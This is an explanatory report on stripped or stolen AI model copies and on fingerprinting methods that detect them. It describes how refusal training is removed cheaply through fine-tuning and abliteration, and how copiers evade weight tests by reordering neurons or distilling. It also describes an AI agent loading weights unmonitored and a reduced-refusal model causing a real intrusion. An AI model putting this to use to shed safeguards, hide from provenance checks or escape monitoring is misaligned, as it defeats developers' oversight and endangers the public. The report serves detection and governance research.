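# Detecting and preventing unconstrained copies of AI models: fork detection and quorum requirements

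## What is an unconstrained copy of an AI model, and how does one arise?

An unconstrained copy of an AI model is a copy, or an altered descendant, that runs without some or all of the limits the developer placed on the original. Such copies are possible because a model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and change it. Programmers call a copy that is developed separately from the original a fork. Fork detection means finding out that an unconstrained copy exists, either while someone is making it or afterwards. Another response is a quorum, which is meant to stop any one person from making the copy alone by requiring at least k of n named parties to agree before an action can happen. For example, three of five company officers might have to agree before anyone may copy a model or start it on a new machine. How well either response can work depends on what a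 copy keeps from the original.

### Weights, and why copying them is cheap

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well and answers questions usefully. This training takes an enormous amount of computation. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives an estimate that a training run using ten times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might cost billions of dollars.

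Copying a trained model requires none of the work of training it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Even the largest models are stored as ordinary files. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, comes as 141 files. Running it requires data-centre hardware, which anyone can rent.

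A developer can easily recognise an exact copy of its model by its hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit gives, for practical purposes, a different one. The developer can search its own servers for the hash of its weights. But rounding the weights to save memory, or training them for another minute, changes the hash completely, so recognising an altered copy takes other methods.

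### Where the constraints sit

Developers limit their models through inner constraints, which are part of the weights, and outer constraints, which surround them. The most common inner constraint is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines harmful requests. Developers can also limit what the model knows by keeping texts about subjects such as dangerous pathogens out of the training data, or by trying to erase what the model has already learned. Outer constraints include filters (separate programs that check questions and answers), monitoring for misuse, account rules such as identity checks and bans, and the developer's ability to correct the model or switch it off.

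A copy of the weights alone has none of the outer constraints, because whoever runs it can choose not to run the filter. Some developers publish filters with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly states in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model.

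A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to shut the model off. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it serves from its own machines. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

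Hardware can tie the outer constraints more closely to the weights. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed to stop the machine's owner from reading its contents. A developer could keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside enclaves. Before sending the decryption key, a remote party can check that the filter and the monitor are in place through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software running on it. Several parties can also each hold a piece of the key, which is one way to build a quorum. A stolen copy of the encrypted weights is useless without the key, but encryption offers no protection once the decrypted weights leak.

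### Four routes to an unconstrained copy

The best-documented route starts from an openly released model. The developer publishes the weights, so the outer constraints never apply to anyone who downloads them, and a third party then removes the inner constraints. The resulting models are usually called "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration edits the weights to suppress refusals while leaving the rest of the model largely intact. Making such a copy involves no theft, and the person who makes it often includes one of these labels in the model's name.

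In a theft or leak, someone copies the complete weights of a model that the developer meant to keep. Security researchers call moving weights out of the systems where they are meant to stay exfiltration. The copy keeps the model's inner constraints but loses the outer ones. In a proposal for tighter security at AI companies, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe two early leaks that happened without a break-in. In 2023 Meta planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but the weights appeared on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement, and a wave of open development followed. In January 2024 a 70-billion-weight model leaked from the French company Mistral. Mistral had apparently shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee at one of them passed it on. In response, Mistral's chief executive suggested that the page hosting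 the leaked weights add an attribution.

In both cases the developer had chosen to give outsiders the complete file, and one recipient was enough to leak it. (Some observers suspected that Meta leaked LLaMA on purpose, which would make it a poor example of a security failure.) Volkov and colleagues think that giving partners and auditors access only through an interface would stop the leaks but ruin the audits, because auditors who see only a model's answers miss too much. They would rather let auditors work with the weights inside secure rooms, where nobody can carry data out.

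Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, which transfers much of that model's ability without copying any weights. The copier chooses which answers to use and can leave out every refusal, so the new model has only the constraints the copier wants. Because its weights come from a separate training run, comparing them with the original's may reveal nothing.

Finally, an employee, or an AI agent with enough permissions, could load the weights a second time on the developer's own systems without the usual logging and monitoring. The weights' hash would match the official one, but the instance would still be a fork because it is unregistered and unmonitored. Kembery uses the term "hidden models" more broadly, for dangerous models that nobody has reported to or registered with the authorities.

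Public evidence for this route is thin, and the nearest case involves runs that the developer had approved. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, disclosed an intrusion that affected internal datasets and service credentials. OpenAI then confirmed that its models were behind it. According to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI was running both with reduced refusals in an internal test of hacking ability. So developers do run less constrained versions of their models in ordinary testing, and such a version has done damage outside the company. An unapproved instance might look much the same from the outside, so any check would have to compare what is running with what somebody authorised.

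### How durable the inner constraints are

Once the outer constraints are gone, the only ones left are those that training put into the model's weights. Researchers found early on that these were weak. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and needed only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals. The same year Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, including the 70-billion-weight version, on a single graphics processor for less than $200. Casper and colleagues cite several later studies with similar results.

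In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the AI news site Transformer. If refusal is that separable from everything else the model has learned, someone can remove it with little loss of the model's other abilities. Free software now automates the removal, which can take as little as a few minutes, according to a public radio report that WYSU (2026) carried in May.

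The most detailed recent figures concern GLM-5.3, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated scenarios. Vonk reports in his account of the study that the low figure is for a false cover story and the high one for edited weights. Anthropic's team edited the weights using about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $4,400, and estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. The edited model refused 2 to 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 percent, and did no worse on science questions. Other people put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

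These sums imply far more than the "few minutes" in the radio report, presumably because GLM-5.3 is much larger than the models hobbyists usually alter. They are still tiny compared with the price of training such a model.

Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the result, and its comparison with Claude needs care. None of the attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, but only the cover story was tested on equal terms. Of the other two methods, one needs more control over the model's input than Anthropic's interface allows, and the other needs the weights, which Anthropic does not release. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Claude's refusal training would hold up better in a stolen copy, since much of its apparent durability comes from outsiders' lack of access to the weights.

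AISI, which has no model to sell, reached a similar view of open models. Safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent ones in 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. AISI also found that the best open models it tested matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so stripped copies are not far behind closed models.

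Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, mostly by adding special training at the end of a model's training. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), AISI judged that anyone could undo the existing methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Work since then has not changed the situation much. Earlier studies had used such different attacks and measures that nobody could compare the defences, so *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title. Researchers continue to propose new defences, including in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

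Keeping harmful knowledge out of a model from the start works better than adding defences after training. In a 2025 project called Deep Ignorance, AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI filtered harmful material out of a model's training data. AISI reports that this was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training, though it also removed many harmless documents. A model trained to refuse still has the harmful knowledge, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to be taught the missing knowledge.

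Casper and colleagues describe several limits of filtering. It seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss failed. It may also work poorly for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. And a user can always give the model the missing text along with the question. More broadly, Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome.

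### How many stripped copies there are

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a tool for removing safeguards). A security researcher's scan on 26 November covered 3,273,389 public model repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). By these figures, about one repository in 500 openly advertises that its safeguards are gone.

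A count of tags can miss many models, because nobody has to label a model honestly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead mapped which models on sharing platforms had been fine-tuned, merged or compressed from which others, and on what data, then trained a classifier on the map. The classifier found more than 11,000 uncensored models, a year before the tag count. The two numbers measure different things, and classifiers make mistakes, but the gap suggests that the tags understate the total. Growth has apparently been fast. NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, if puresource-news's summary of the public radio report is accurate. None of these counts includes copies kept on private machines.

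Hugging Face's rules prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platforms' terms, but they do not ban stripped models as such. They also let the company moderate other material case by case, and ConductAtlas notes that they give no criteria for doing so. Enforcement looks uneven. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available in November, as were models that other uploaders described as built for attacks. The remaining GLM-5.3 had a claimed refusal rate of 7.5 percent on harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

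A ban on all models with safeguards removed would interfere with legitimate work. Security teams use models that do not refuse requests to look for weaknesses in their own systems. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that Abliteration AI sells access to its own altered GLM-5.3 for security testing but does not offer the weights for download, so the company keeps account controls that it would lose by releasing them. Similarly, Anthropic provides Claude Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders. According to longform.social, it is the same model as Claude Fable 5 with certain safeguards removed. Safety researchers also need weights that they can inspect and modify.

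Experts disagree about whether the benefits of these models outweigh the risks. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the Transformer article, collects some of their views. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the removal tools, believes that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, accepts that the models help defenders but sees obvious risks in giving them to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not make up for the risks, partly because nobody can take back a released model. Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, would like to see work on ways for users to adapt a model to their needs without removing all of its safeguards.

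## Can a copy be recognised from its weights?

Any change to a model's weights changes its hash, so researchers try to recognise modified copies by fingerprints, which are features of the weights that survive the usual modifications but differ between models trained separately. The best tests identify ordinary descendants of public models almost without error. Some of these tests fail after long further training, after someone removes whole parts of the model, or when the copier knows how the test works.

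### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest fingerprint treats all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers. Two such lists, a and b, can be compared by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a as a vector. Lists that point in the same direction score 1. Unrelated lists with billions of entries score close to 0, because the positive and negative products cancel out.

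*HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten models other groups had built from it. All ten scored above 0.99 for similarity, including two trained further on 20 gigabytes of text, mostly to teach them Chinese. Four models with the same architecture that were trained separately scored below 0.02. Training starts from random weights and changes them a lot, whereas fine-tuning makes only small adjustments to the trained weights.

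Most other everyday modifications also leave the direction of the list almost unchanged:

- **Compression** rounds each weight to fewer digits. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, measured 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a version with about four bits per weight, and 0.003 between that version and an unrelated model of the same shape.
- **Pruning individual weights** sets the least useful ones to zero. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, found similarities of about 0.96 for three copies of Llama 2 treated this way.
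- **Merging** averages the weights of several models, usually fine-tunes of the same base. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.999 between one merged model and each of its three parents.

Structural pruning is harder to handle because it removes whole neurons or layers, so the two lists no longer line up and their similarity drops to about zero. Long further training also lowers the similarity. Llemma, a mathematics model, was made by training Llama 2 on roughly 700 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words), about a third of the original amount. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a similarity of 0.51 between Llemma and Llama 2.

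Small choices in how similarity is calculated can affect the result more than the modification itself. For WizardMath, a light fine-tune of Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.025, which suggests an unrelated model. Tang and colleagues reported 0.9996 for the same pair, probably because they matched up corresponding weights before comparing them. Matching matters because a fine-tune that adds a few tokens to the vocabulary can shift every later entry in the list.

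### Quantities that reordering leaves unchanged

A copier can defeat the direct comparison without training the model further. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum. If someone swaps two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers, but its weights are in a different order. When Tang and colleagues reordered Llama 3.1 8B throughout in this way, its similarity to the original fell to 0.04.

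The attention part of each layer, which relates the words of a text to one another, allows a subtler disguise. Two of its weight matrices, Q and K, affect the result only through the product QKᵀ. Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix C and K by the inverse transpose of C changes both matrices but leaves the product alone:

(QC)(KC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QCC⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

Zeng and colleagues therefore compare products in which such changes cancel. If E holds the model's internal codes for 4,096 chosen tokens, V and O are the other two attention matrices, and W₁ and W₂ are the matrices on either side of the neurons, their three quantities are

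E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ,  E V O Eᵀ  and  E W₁ W₂ Eᵀ.

The E on each side also cancels any reordering of the codes themselves. The chosen tokens are rare ones because further training changes those least. On these measures, the ten LLaMA descendants scored between 0.91 and 1.00, and the independent models scored at most 0.03.

Disguise-proof quantities are more sensitive to further training. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the score fell to 0.46 for a Llama 2 descendant trained on 13 billion more tokens, and to 0.02 for Llemma, compared with 0.51 for the plain comparison. Structurally pruned copies scored between 0.29 and 0.57.

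Spectral fingerprints use a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions. Reordering or rotating the rows and columns does not change these values. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), some methods compute spectra from products of attention matrices. C cancels in these products, so neither C nor reordering changes the fingerprint.

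### Comparing what happens inside the model

Another approach runs both models on the same text and compares their activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes along the way. Zhang and colleagues' method, REEF, uses 200 questions and a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). It checks whether questions that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. With one row per question in the matrices A and B, and after subtracting each column's average,

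CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It does not depend on the order of the columns, so reordering neurons has no effect, and the two models can have different widths, so structural pruning does not rule out a comparison.

In REEF's own evaluation, descendants of Llama 2 had an average similarity score of 0.96, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. Llemma, one of the descendants, scored 0.996, and a version of Llama 2 pruned from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion scored 0.97.

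Tang and colleagues were much less favourable in October 2026. They showed that the usual CKA formula is biased when there are few questions and many activations. Two sets of random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, scored 0.976, which a corrected formula reduced to 0.001. But the method still didn't work with the correction, because seven models from separate training runs scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike, perhaps because developers use similar data.

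It is unclear why REEF's evaluation found much lower scores for unrelated models than Tang's did. Both teams used 200 questions from the same dataset and activations from the same layer, but they mostly tested different models, and the ones Tang's team tested were generally newer.

Their alternative looks at how the activations change from layer to layer. If h(l) is the list of activations after layer l, the method records three numbers for each layer and each question:

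- the relative size of the layer's change, |h(l+1) − h(l)| / |h(l)|
- how much that relative size differs from the previous layer's
- the total distance from the starting point, |h(l+1) − h(0)|

The method then subtracts what is common to all questions, rescales the three numbers and computes the average cosine similarity between the two models. Tang's team tested it on 56 models from seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The direct comparison covered somewhat fewer pairs because it cannot read some compressed files. The team counted a pair as a copy if it scored 0.5 or more.

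| Method | Llemma (long further training) | Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion weights | Average of unrelated pairs | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of all weights | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 91.7% | 100% |
| HuRef's products | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 100% | 0% |
| Layer-to-layer changes | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

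REEF would do better with a higher cutoff, but no cutoff would separate all the related pairs from the unrelated ones. Even with the corrected formula, one small Qwen model scored as more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674). The perfect result in the last row comes from the team that designed the method, and other groups have had little time to check it.

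CKA can also compare weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to spectral fingerprints. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) first finds the reordering that best lines up two models' weights, then compares them with an unbiased form of CKA. This method separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without error, in under 30 seconds on one graphics card.

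Shared training data can make two models resemble each other as strongly as copying does. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared 32 models from nine families using 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, it took the 20 tokens that each model ranked most likely near its final layer. It scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens they shared by the number that appeared in either list, then averaging over the prompts.

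Models with the same training data but no shared weights scored 0.48 on this measure, higher than fine-tunes and their true base models (0.39). Models with no documented connection averaged 0.22. Each of the two higher figures comes from only three pairs, but models that other organisations trained on the same data also showed the effect. When Wu's team searched for the parents of five models, the true parent always ranked in the top two but came first only once. Compressing a model to eight bits barely changed its fingerprint (0.92). At four bits the score fell to between 0.82 and 0.85, barely above the 0.81 for the most similar pair of different models. The method is therefore better for narrowing a list of suspects than for proving that one of them is a copy.

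### A test with a known error rate

A similarity score means little unless we know how often unrelated models reach it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate this directly in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their test tries to reject the assumption that the two models started from separate random weights (the null hypothesis). It produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if that assumption is true.

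The calculation relies on the order of the neurons being arbitrary, which also helps a copier disguise a model. Before training, every neuron gets its weights at random from the same distribution, and the usual training methods treat all neurons alike. Training was therefore equally likely to produce the same model with its neurons in any other order, but a fine-tuned copy inherits the order of the original.

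Suppose a layer has three neurons with one incoming weight each. In model A the weights are 2, −1 and 5. In model B they are 2.1, −0.8 and 4.9. The table shows the sum of squared differences from B for each of the six orders of A's neurons.

| Order of A's neurons | Distance from B |
|---|---|
| 2, −1, 5 (actual) | 0.06 |
| 5, −1, 2 | 16.86 |
| −1, 2, 5 | 17.46 |
| 5, 2, −1 | 51.06 |
| −1, 5, 2 | 51.66 |
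| 2, 5, −1 | 68.46 |

The actual order fits best. If the models were independent, this would happen by chance one time in six, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This evidence is weak only because the layer is so small. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers have thousands of neurons.

Nobody can try all the orders of a real layer, so the test draws T of them at random. If b of these fit B at least as well as the actual order,

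p = (1 + b) / (T + 1)

With 99 random orders, p cannot go below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues also use a faster version that pairs each neuron in A with a similar one in B and checks whether the partners sit in the same positions. For h neurons, with d the difference in position within each pair, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

For independent models, r is near 0 with a known spread, so the test can convert r into a p-value. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

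Zhu's team compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama 7B's architecture. The faster version of the test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma. The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as independent. So shared data does not cause the false matches that it causes with TokenPrint. The test also showed that the leaked Mistral model shares its origin with Meta's Llama 2.

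The guarantee holds whatever data either model was trained on, and only one of the two has to meet the assumptions about training. A developer can therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting whoever made the suspect model. A high p-value is less informative, because the exact test will probably miss a copy if the copier reorders its neurons after fine-tuning. The test also cannot compare models of different shapes.

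For these cases Zhu and colleagues built a second test. In many models each neuron has two separate sets of input weights, and reordering the neurons has to move both sets together. The test matches neurons between the two models once with each set, then checks whether the matchings agree. It works across architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had kept when pruning it to 3 billion weights. The result is not guaranteed to be a valid p-value, although it behaved like one on 141 pairs of independent models. Neither test shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

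### Checking public models in bulk

More than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no documentation of what they were built from, according to figures that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Their tool, modelDNA, is meant to identify a model's origins with little data and computation. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model instead of all 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes without a graphics processor. The positions it samples depend only on the role and size of each matrix, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape.

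The tool combines four kinds of evidence, including cosine similarity and spectra, into a probability for each possible parent. It reports a parent only if the probability is 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on models whose makers had documented the parent. It found the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and flagged none of the 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. The result is encouraging, but even if all the pairs were independent, zero errors in 107 would be compatible with a false positive rate of almost 3 percent.

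ModelDNA can also work out what went into a merged model. A merge is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so its sampled weights y should be close to the same average of the parents' samples. The difficulty is that the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base and look almost identical. The tool therefore subtracts the base x₀ and fits only the changes that each fine-tune made:

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

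The fitted βᵢ are the parents' shares. For Monarch-7B, the method recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 published by the model's author. It still labelled the case ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The method also needs a list of possible parents. If the true parent is missing from that list, the shares describe more distant ancestors.

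A negative result from modelDNA is much weaker evidence than a positive one. SOLAR-10.7B was made by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers, but the tool reported no match and noted the different number of layers. A reader who sees only the verdict could mistake "no match" for evidence of independent training.

### What a copier who knows the test can achieve

Rearranging the weights takes almost no effort and does not harm the model, but it defeats direct comparison and the exact p-value. Most of the newer methods still work after the weights are rearranged, though perhaps not after every kind of rearrangement. Zeng and colleagues believed that their three products covered every rearrangement that keeps a model's architecture and answers intact, but Zhu and colleagues later found others that they missed. Bin Adil and Aamir treat a model that fails the direct comparison but matches on its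 spectra as suspicious in itself, because that combination may reveal an attempt to disguise a copy.

Training the copy to look different takes more compute and has so far worked badly. When Zeng and colleagues trained a LLaMA fine-tune to move its weights away from the direction of the original weights, its average score on eight benchmarks had fallen from 62.5 to 40.3 when the similarity was down to 0.97. At 0.87, the model scored close to chance. They tested only one way of moving the weights, so another might still work.

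Tang and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the test except for the owner's questions. The attacker made the copy look completely different from the original on the attacker's own questions, but the similarity on the owner's secret questions stayed above 0.5. Stronger attempts to disguise the copy mainly damaged the model. An owner who publishes the questions would lose this protection.

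A copier could also rebuild parts of the model. Zhu and colleagues retrained each of the 32 feed-forward blocks of a Llama 2 descendant from scratch, one at a time, and their second test still detected the connection in every retrained block. They did not test a model with all 32 blocks replaced. Enough further training to weaken the older methods takes a lot of computing time. Zhang and colleagues cite 25,000 hours of graphics-processor time for training a 7-billion-weight model on another 500 billion tokens.

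These tests can't detect a distilled copy, because the new model inherits none of the original's weights. A copier with enough computing power can therefore always evade them, but distillation costs far more than the few thousand dollars it takes to strip a model's refusals.

### The Pangu dispute

The most public use of a weight fingerprint so far was inconclusive. On 30 June 2025 Huawei openly released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. On 4 July an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub that found an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, as Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). TMTPost (2025) reported that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

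HonestAGI measured the spread (standard deviation) of the attention weights in each layer, which gives a curve with one point per layer. The correlation between the Pangu and Qwen curves was 0.927. By HonestAGI's own figures, unrelated models usually reach about 0.3 to 0.7 and derived models more than 0.9. HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

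Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said Huawei had built Pangu entirely on its own Ascend chips and had not made it by further training another company's model. The lab also acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would explain the copyright notice, which is evidence about the code, not the weights. A former employee also alleged that Pangu reused parts of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). The HonestAGI analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

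Bin Adil and Aamir use the same statistic as one of their four kinds of evidence. They object that people argued for days about the 0.927 score before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

The statistic reduces millions of weights to one number per layer. This allows comparison between models of very different sizes but discards most of what makes a model unique, so two developers with similar designs and training settings could plausibly end up with similar curves. Anyone who compares a new model with many older ones will also tend to publish the highest score, which is more likely to be high by chance than a score from a single planned comparison.

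The accusation may still be true, but a high correlation on one coarse measure, reported by an anonymous source and without a well-tested error rate, could not settle it. Zhu and colleagues' second test compares individual neurons and can handle different architectures, so it would in principle give stronger evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, and modelDNA reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model.

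### Getting hold of the weights

All the tests that reliably separate copies from unrelated models need access to the suspected copy's weights or internal activations. The weights are available for the thousands of models on Hugging Face that have had their refusals removed. Removing refusals usually changes the weights far less than Llemma's long training did, so these tests should easily identify the parent model, although they would not show that the refusals are gone. An auditor or a court could also demand the weights in a licence dispute.

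Zeng and colleagues suggested that developers who want to keep their weights secret could publish only the fingerprint. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes HuRef as using zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove that a fingerprint is genuine without revealing the weights behind it. This would let a developer that has copied nothing answer an accusation like the one against Huawei. But it depends on the suspect's cooperation, and someone hiding a stolen copy on a private server has a strong reason to refuse. Outsiders can then examine at most the copy's answers.

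## Can a copy be recognised from its answers alone?

When a copied model runs as an online service, an investigator can only ask it questions and study the answers, as any customer could. Computer scientists call this black-box access. Some services also return the probability the model assigned to each token, which makes a copy easier to recognise.

Answers are noisier evidence than weights. A service can change a model's answers without changing its weights by putting hidden instructions in front of every question, adjusting how randomly the model picks its words, or letting it look things up first. Unrelated models also often give the same answer, sometimes simply because it is correct. A black-box test therefore needs questions that the original and its descendants answer alike and other models answer differently. The owner can plant such questions before releasing the model, or search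 for ones that already set the model apart. Both approaches can catch most ordinary copies under good conditions, but they are much less reliable against a copier who tries to avoid detection.

### Planting secret questions and answers

To plant a fingerprint, the owner writes a list of questions, picks an unusual answer to each, and fine-tunes the model until it gives those answers. A copy of the weights will give the same answers, so the owner can later put the questions to a suspect service and count the matches.

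Pairs whose questions are strings of random words hardly affect the model's normal behaviour, but a service can easily filter those questions out because they look nothing like a customer's. Ordinary English questions are harder to spot, but training a model to continue them with random words damages it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the model became noticeably worse once it carried more than 256 pairs of this second kind.

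The solution was to use answers that are uncommon but still make sense. The method starts with an ordinary sentence and ranks all the tokens that the original model might produce next. It excludes the most likely ones, which together have 80 percent of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. For example, one question is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". Most writers would continue with "in", but the planted answer begins with "as enzymes".

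Fine-tuning then raises the probability of each planted answer. To protect the model's other abilities, the team mixes in text that the original model wrote and moves the weights partway back to their original values after every step. They planted 24,576 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B this way without a significant loss of quality, whereas earlier schemes had planted about a hundred.

Many of the planted question-and-answer pairs survive ordinary modifications. After further training on a common set of instructions, the model still gave 77 percent of the planted answers when there were 1,024 of them, and more than 60 percent when there were 8,192. After the model was merged in equal parts with Meta's chat version, it gave 61 percent of 1,024. Adding hidden instructions before the question reduced matches to 55 percent, but matches rose to 98.5 percent when the pairs had been planted with such instructions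 in place.

Owners need many pairs because each may work only once. An accusation can reveal the question, and other services can then block it. With many pairs, the owner can also plant a different set in each recipient's copy and use them to identify who leaked a model. That could have helped Mistral trace its 2024 leak.

Recipients could compare their copies to find the pairs that differ. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each pair to a random selection of recipients, so that any small group has some pairs in common. In simulations with 2,048 recipients, three of whom worked together, the owner almost always identified one of the three once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy.

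### The odds of an accidental match

An unrelated model will sometimes give a secret answer by luck. If it does so with probability q on each question, and the questions are independent, its chance of giving at least m secret answers out of M is

P = Σ C(M, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᴹ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to M,

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of M.

Two reasonable values for q are 0.1 and 1/3. The first comes from Nasery and colleagues, who checked public models without fingerprints and found that most of them gave most of the secret answers a probability below 0.1. The second is a guaranteed ceiling. The owner picked each answer at random from three candidates, so a model whose maker knows nothing about the choice can match it at most one time in three, on average.

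| Matches required | Chance if q = 0.1 | Chance if q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 5 |
| 8 of 10 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 300 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 59,000 |
| 60 of 100 | below 1 in 10²¹ | below 1 in 1.5 million |

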